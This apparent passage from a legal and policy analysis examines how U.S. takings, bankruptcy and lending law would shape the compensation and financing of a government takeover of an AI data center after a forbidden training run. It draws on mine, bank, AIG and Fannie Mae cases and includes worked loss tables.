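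The justices disagreed about who should bear the mine's losses. Four thought that the government had become the proprietor and had to bear all of them unless the two sides had agreed otherwise, even if the owner would have lost more without the seizure. Justice Reed would have charged the government only for losses that it caused. Four dissenters would have awarded nothing because the company had not shown that the seizure cost it anything. Reed's vote decided the case, so his narrower rule is the safer guide.

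Suppose the manager of the 100-megawatt example site stops a forbidden training run and the AI developer stops paying rent. Under Reed's rule, the government could argue that the breach caused the loss, since the licence never allowed the run. Its argument would be weaker if the manager then left the chips idle for six months without looking for another tenant.

The usual compensation for temporary control of a business is the reasonable value of its use, which is roughly what someone would have paid to rent it. A forced sale is permanent, so the owner would claim the property's market value instead.

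Bank owners have had less success than Pewee with takings claims. The Resolution Trust Corporation entered the offices of Saratoga, a California savings and loan association, in November 1989 and liquidated most of the business the following June. Its owner argued that this was a physical taking, but the Federal Circuit rejected the claim in *California Housing Securities Inc v. United States* (1992).

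Property owners normally have the right to exclude others, including government officials. The Federal Circuit held that Saratoga had no such right when regulators could lawfully put it into conservatorship or receivership. Saratoga had chosen to enter a closely regulated business, knew the grounds for a takeover, and had received federal deposit insurance in exchange. The court distinguished Pewee's mine because the power to seize mines appeared suddenly, after the company had started producing coal.

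The Federal Circuit's *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994) applied the same reasoning to a New York bank that its regulator had declared insolvent after a surprise inspection set off rumours and a run. The owner insisted that the bank had been solvent. The owner also argued that the government had gone too far in regulating the bank, which can be a taking even if nobody enters the building. To decide such claims, courts consider the character of the government's action, its economic impact and whether it upset the owner's reasonable expectations. The judges thought the third factor defeated the claim, because anyone who invests in a bank should expect regulators to enforce banking law.

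Model weights might have stronger protection than the building. Golden Pacific's owner relied on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the Supreme Court found that a law forcing a company to disclose trade secrets could be a taking. The Federal Circuit replied that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret but not to an investment in a bank. Developers usually keep their weights as trade secrets, so a manager who sold them with the site could create a takings claim even if the takeover of the building did not.

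### Shareholders of AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued the insurer AIG with a loan of up to $85 billion, and the government took almost 80% of the company in return. Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive, sued. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the government had no authority to demand the shares. But he awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and left its shareholders with nothing. An appeals court threw out the claim in 2017, ruling that it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2018.

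The trial judge's reasoning would not help a government that took over a profitable data center, because the owner would not otherwise have faced bankruptcy. The government might argue that it could lawfully have closed the site, so the owner lost only the difference between a takeover and a closure. That argument is plausible where the law clearly allows closure, but none of these cases tested it.

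Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also sought compensation for the sweep of the companies' profits to the Treasury, but their takings claims failed. A ruling reproduced by Fed Circuit Blog (2022) dismissed the shareholders' direct claims for lack of standing, the legal right to bring them. Shareholders also sued on behalf of the companies, but the Federal Circuit held that the companies had lost their right to exclude the government by 2008, when Congress gave their regulator unrestricted authority to impose a conservatorship. The court ruled against two more shareholders in August 2025, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).

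Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac won a contract claim against FHFA, the companies' conservator. In 2023 a jury found that FHFA had broken an implied duty to deal fairly with them and awarded $612.4 million, which interest raised to $812 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment on 24 July 2026, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

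FHFA had relied on a statute that bars courts from restraining a conservator. The D.C. Circuit's *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* explains that the statute prevents injunctions but not damages for breach of contract. A conservator can therefore stay within its legal powers and still owe shareholders money.

By the end of 2022 the companies had paid the Treasury $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old dividend, and the $812 million award was about half of one per cent of that difference. The court also refused to let one group of shareholders seek $48 billion. But the case took 13 years, and a data center owner could bring a similar one if the manager sent the site's surplus revenue to the government. A takeover law could reduce that risk by specifying beforehand who receives any surplus.

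### Would a takeover clause in the licence lower the bill?

The bank cases suggest that a government could reduce the compensation it owes by writing a takeover clause into every data center licence from the start, so that no owner could later claim to be surprised. The clause would probably help, but a data center owner would have better arguments against it than a bank has.

One argument is that the bank received deposit insurance in exchange, and could hardly attract customers without it. A data center licence might offer only permission to run computers that the owner bought and installed on its own land. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that by choosing to sell raisins, growers had accepted a rule that made them hand over part of their crop. The Supreme Court replied that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can grant in return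 for giving up the right to compensation. A data center owner could argue the same about selling computing time.

The owner could also point out that the Federal Circuit stressed the long history of bank regulation, and that AI data centers have no such history. Section 188 of the Atomic Energy Act further weakens the government's case. Although every American nuclear plant needs a licence and the act has allowed takeovers since 1954, Congress promised to pay for the use of any plant the government takes over.

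The government could cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court accepted that a permit can require an owner to let others onto its property if the condition fits the permit's purpose and is proportionate to the harm. A licence clause that allowed a temporary manager after a court had confirmed a serious breach would meet this test better than one that let the government keep the site. The government's argument would be stronger still if the owner received a real benefit with the licence, such as federal land, a faster grid connection or a public loan guarantee.

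Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer some support for adding a takeover power after investors have bought in. Fannie's shares had traded publicly since 1968 and Freddie's since 1989, but Congress gave FHFA its broad powers less than six weeks before it took control. The courts still rejected the shareholders' takings claims. However, both companies held federal charters and had long benefited from investors' belief that the government would back them. A privately funded data center built before the power was enacted would look more like Pewee's mine.

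A clause in an American licence also might not limit a foreign owner's claim under international law. Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) notes that there are more than 2,200 bilateral investment treaties, which can let investors bring arbitration claims against a host government. A foreign owner that lost in an American court might be able to try again in arbitration.

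### Selling a wrongdoer's licence to pay its creditors

American broadcasting law has a way to pay innocent lenders without rewarding the company that broke the rules. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) normally refuses to let a broadcaster sell its licence while deciding whether to revoke it for misconduct, because the owner could otherwise escape the penalty by selling.

In *Second Thursday* (1970), named after a bankrupt broadcaster, the FCC made an exception. A bankrupt station may be sold if the people accused of misconduct will have no role in it afterwards and will gain nothing from the sale, or so little that the interests of innocent creditors outweigh the gain. If one of the accused personally guaranteed the station's debt, repaying the lenders can count as a gain because it frees that person from the guarantee.

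A similar rule for data centers would let an approved buyer take over the licence and keep the site working, while the sale proceeds went to lenders, suppliers and customers. The rule would be easiest to apply when the debts exceed the sale price, since the owner would get nothing anyway. If money is left over, the government would need a separate legal reason to withhold it from the owner, such as an unpaid fine.

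### How bankruptcy could block a takeover

An operator might file for bankruptcy to resist an appointed manager. It would not have to be insolvent, although a court can dismiss a filing made in bad faith. Filing triggers the automatic stay, which stops most lawsuits and seizures against the company. An exception lets the government keep enforcing safety and other regulatory laws, but not collect money judgments. The government could therefore probably still enforce an order to stop a forbidden training run, but it would have to wait to collect fines.

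A receiver's position would be less secure. The Bankruptcy Code generally requires a receiver appointed before the bankruptcy to return the property to the company or its trustee, unless the bankruptcy court finds that creditors would be better off if the receiver kept it. The government could argue that its receiver was enforcing safety law and should stay, but it might lose. If it lost, it could ask the bankruptcy court to replace the company's managers with a trustee on grounds such as dishonesty or gross mismanagement.

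The Supreme Court limited regulators further in *FCC v. NextWave* (2003). NextWave had bid about $4.7 billion for mobile phone licences in 1996, mostly on credit from the government. After it filed for bankruptcy and missed payments, the FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again for almost $16 billion. The Court ruled 8–1 that the cancellation was unlawful. The Bankruptcy Code bars the government from revoking a licence solely because a bankrupt company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy could discharge, even if the government has a regulatory motive.

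If an operator is fined for running a forbidden training job and loses its licence for not paying, NextWave might protect it. NextWave would not protect an operator that lost its licence for running the job, so the authority should base any revocation on the breach itself.

Congress could avoid most of these problems by keeping AI data centers out of ordinary bankruptcy, as it does with banks. According to the Congressional Research Service, banks get special treatment partly because their failures can put federal money at risk. Congress would need a different reason for data centers, such as the danger of returning a site to managers who had defied a safety order.

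### How the debt complicates a takeover

The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes a typical arrangement in which a technology company and an investment fund create a special-purpose vehicle, which borrows money, builds the data center and leases it to the technology company. The largest example is Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the site's vehicle and Meta owns 20%. The vehicle raised $30 billion in October 2025, including about $27 billion in loans. Quinn Emanuel has an interest in stressing what could go wrong because, as Stan (2026) noted in *Quinn Emanuel maps how AI data centre debt could unravel*, the firm could win the court work if the deals fail.

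Many of these loans end up as bonds that pay investors from tenants' rent. About $58.5 billion of such bonds were outstanding in late February 2026, according to Compute Law Blog's *Bonds backed by AI data center revenue (securitization)*. Borrowers typically borrow 65% to 70% of the property's value. The blog found no public report of a default as of May 2026, but many private loans leave no public record.

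Other lenders take the chips themselves as security. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 against its chips and customer contracts, at an average interest rate of about 11%. This security is hard to value. Quinn Emanuel notes that CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, while lawyers and engineers usually expect chips to stay useful for three to four years and some analysts expect only two to three. The rent for Nvidia's H100 chip had fallen by 70% to 90% since 2023.

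Loan agreements commonly treat the appointment of a receiver, seizure by a government or the loss of an essential licence as a default, even if the borrower has made every payment. The lender can then demand the whole loan at once. It can also try to take control of the borrower's bank accounts or ask a court to appoint a receiver the lender has chosen. An authority that appointed a manager might therefore face a request for a different one within days.

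A takeover could lead to loan defaults even at sites that had followed the rules. Most data center loans contain cross-default clauses, which let a default on one loan trigger defaults on the borrower's others. If the cloud company at the example site had borrowed against ten data centers, a takeover of one could put the loans on the other nine in default. A takeover law could suspend these clauses for 90 days, which is how long a bank's receiver can stop the other party from ending a contract.

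Lenders can also help, because their contracts often include a step-in right. They can usually use it only after giving the operator notice and a chance to correct the problem. An authority could give lenders ten days to install an operator from an approved list before it asked a court for a manager. The lenders would pay, and an owner that had agreed to the step-in right in its loan contract could hardly claim a taking by the government. But lenders mainly care about rent and might choose an operator that would keep a large tenant happy, so the authority would have to stop the forbidden work before they stepped in.

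Guarantees could move some of the loss to the company that caused it. Meta promised to compensate Hyperion's investors by up to $28 billion if the site is worth less than an agreed amount when the initial lease ends. If the AI developer at the example site had made a similar promise that also covered its own breaches, it would have to pay the lenders' shortfall. The wording of a guarantee determines which losses it covers. Google's promise to cover another company's lease payments at a site in New York State, for example, applies only after construction finishes and the lease begins.

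### The losses at the example site

Suppose the example site cost $4.0 billion and its special-purpose vehicle owns both the building and the chips. The vehicle borrowed $2.8 billion, or 70% of the cost, and its owners put in the other $1.2 billion.

The $4.0 billion figure is reasonable, though perhaps a little low for a new site. Hyperion's $30 billion is for a campus of 2 to 5 gigawatts, or $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion per 100 megawatts, apparently without the chips. That would leave $2.5 billion to $3.4 billion of the $4.0 billion for the example site's 80,000 chips, or about $31,000 to $43,000 each, including servers and networking. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, or $5 billion to $6 billion for a site of this size.

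After nine months under a manager, the site sells for $2.4 billion, 60% of its cost. The manager's costs, after any rent from lawful tenants, are $0.15 billion. The lenders receive the remaining $2.25 billion, about 80% of what they are owed, and the owners get nothing. If a court instead orders the state to pay the site's full cost of $4.0 billion, the state can keep the $2.25 billion, so taxpayers lose $1.75 billion.

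| Sale price | Left after the manager's costs | Lenders receive | Owners receive | Taxpayers' loss if the state pays $4.0 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.6 billion (90%) | $3.45 billion | $2.8 billion (100%) | $0.65 billion | $0.55 billion |
| $3.0 billion (75%) | $2.85 billion | $2.8 billion (100%) | $0.05 billion | $1.15 billion |
| $2.4 billion (60%) | $2.25 billion | $2.25 billion (80%) | $0 | $1.75 billion |
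| $1.6 billion (40%) | $1.45 billion | $1.45 billion (52%) | $0 | $2.55 billion |

Compensation law determines who bears the loss but does not change its size. If the site sells for 60% of its cost, the total loss is $1.75 billion. Without compensation, the owners lose $1.2 billion and the lenders $0.55 billion. The lenders get all their money back only if the site sells for at least $2.95 billion, or about 74% of its cost.

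The takeover would cause only part of the loss, because the chips would have lost value with age anyway. Suppose they cost $3.0 billion, were new when the manager arrived and lose value evenly over their useful life.

| Useful life of the chips | Value lost in nine months | Rest of the $1.6 billion fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $0.375 billion | $1.225 billion |
| Three years | $0.75 billion | $0.85 billion |
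| Two years | $1.125 billion | $0.475 billion |

The last column shows how much of the fall in value is left to be explained by causes such as a hurried sale, a shortage of approved buyers or the loss of the main tenant. Under Justice Reed's rule, the government would try to show that ordinary ageing and the owner's breach explained most of the fall. Estimates of an AI chip's useful life, on which experts disagree, could therefore change the compensation by hundreds of millions of dollars.

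The state could also owe more than $4.0 billion, since an owner can claim market value rather than cost. If a buyer would have paid $5 billion for the site as a going concern before the takeover, taxpayers would lose $2.75 billion after a 60% sale. If the manager returned the site instead of selling it, the owner would probably claim only the value of nine months' use, or $0.6 billion at an assumed rent of $0.8 billion a year after running costs.

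The $150 million for the manager is hard to check because nobody has done the job before. Electricity for nine months at full power would cost about $39 million, assuming a price of $60 per megawatt-hour. That leaves about $111 million for staff, repairs, security and lawyers, or more if lawful tenants keep paying. A long court fight or a large empty section of the site could use up the money quickly.

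Unpaid interest would add to the lenders' losses. At 5.46%, the average rate that Compute Law Blog gives for the safest data center bonds in 2025, nine months' interest on $2.8 billion is about $115 million. At CoreWeave's 11%, it is $231 million. Lenders that expected a takeover clause to cost them money would also charge higher interest from the start. An extra half a percentage point on $2.8 billion is $14 million a year, which honest operators would have to pay too.

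One reason to make lenders bear the loss is that they chose to make the loan and could have demanded better safeguards. But their money often comes from the public. Quinn Emanuel reports that state pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania invested in a Blue Owl fund that helped finance both Meta's Hyperion site and several of Oracle's data centers. Protecting taxpayers at the lenders' expense could therefore reduce the pension plans' returns.

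Customers could also lose money. Suppose the smaller customers had paid $0.1 billion in advance and would spend $0.15 billion moving their work elsewhere. If they get nothing back, the total loss after a 60% sale rises from $1.75 billion to $2.0 billion. These customers would probably rank behind the lenders, much as suppliers do when a bank fails.

A takeover law could pay customers first, since protecting them is one of the main reasons not to close the site. Paying customers their full $0.25 billion before the lenders would reduce the lenders' recovery from $2.25 billion to $2.0 billion, or about 71% of what they are owed. Keeping the lawful tenants' machines running until the tenants can move might be cheaper, if it avoids most of the moving costs and brings in rent.

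If the site sold for 90% of its cost, the owners would receive $0.65 billion after the lenders were paid. If the owners had taken part in the breach, a rule like *Second Thursday* would block the sale unless they gave up that money. If only the AI developer was at fault, the owners would have a much stronger case for keeping the money.

### Paying for a takeover in advance

The manager needs cash on the first day, long before a court decides who owes compensation. A government could arrange this money through bonds, an industry levy, insurance or shared liability.

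An operator could post a bond or bank guarantee before receiving its licence, and the authority could draw on it after a confirmed breach. Oil and gas companies already do this to cover the cost of cleaning up their sites. Columbia Law School's *Decommissioning Data Centers* reports that in Ohio, data centers of at least 25 megawatts with weak credit must provide financial security for their electricity commitments. Susquehanna County in Pennsylvania requires bonds for removing disused data centers.

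A $150 million bond would cover the manager's calculated costs at the example site. At an assumed annual fee of 2%, it would cost the operator $3 million a year. The bond should be payable on demand, because an operator that disputes the breach might tell the bond's issuer not to pay. A bond covering a $1.75 billion compensation bill would cost $35 million a year at the same rate, and smaller operators might not be able to afford or obtain one.

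An industry levy, paid into a fund like the one that banks pay into, could be fairly cheap for data centers if takeovers were rare. Suppose there were 50 licensed sites and one takeover every ten years that would otherwise cost taxpayers $1.75 billion. Each site would need to pay an average of $3.5 million a year. But after two years the fund would hold only $350 million, so it would need authority to borrow in case the takeover came early. Riskier operators should pay more so that careful ones don't subsidise them.

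Insurers generally will not cover a company's deliberate lawbreaking, and such coverage would weaken the deterrent effect of a takeover. They might cover innocent parties, such as a landlord whose tenant broke the rules or a customer that had to move. An insurer would also have a reason to inspect the site and charge more if its controls were poor. Premiums would be hard to set, though, because there has never been a takeover of this kind.

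**Shared liability.** Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that leading AI companies share the cost of a catastrophe when the responsible company cannot cover it. Riskier companies would pay a larger share, which might depend on their computing power, model size and revenue. This would give the companies a financial reason to monitor one another. They could also set up a mutual insurer that offered better terms to members that met safety standards.

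Friedman designed the plan for catastrophic damage, not takeover costs. In its simplest version, other companies pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so taking over a solvent operator's data center would not trigger payments. A lower threshold would bring in money sooner but would make competitors pay for a breach they did not commit. Those competitors might also be the most likely buyers of the site, which would give them a reason to report a rival and then bid low.

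| Method | Who pays | Is the money ready on the first day? | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | The operator | Yes, if payable on demand | The manager's first months |
| Industry levy | All licensed operators | Yes, once the fund is large enough or can borrow | Compensation and unusually large costs |
| Insurance | Landlords, lenders and customers, through premiums | Probably not, because insurers investigate claims | Losses of innocent parties |
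| Shared liability | Other AI companies | Probably not | Catastrophic damage that one company cannot pay for |

A bond combined with a levy looks most practical. The bond makes each operator pay for its own manager, and the levy spreads the cost of a rare, large compensation award across operators. The authority should be able to borrow against future levies so it does not depend on Congress for money as the Resolution Trust Corporation did. It should also recover what it can from the company that breached, so compliant operators pay only the remainder.
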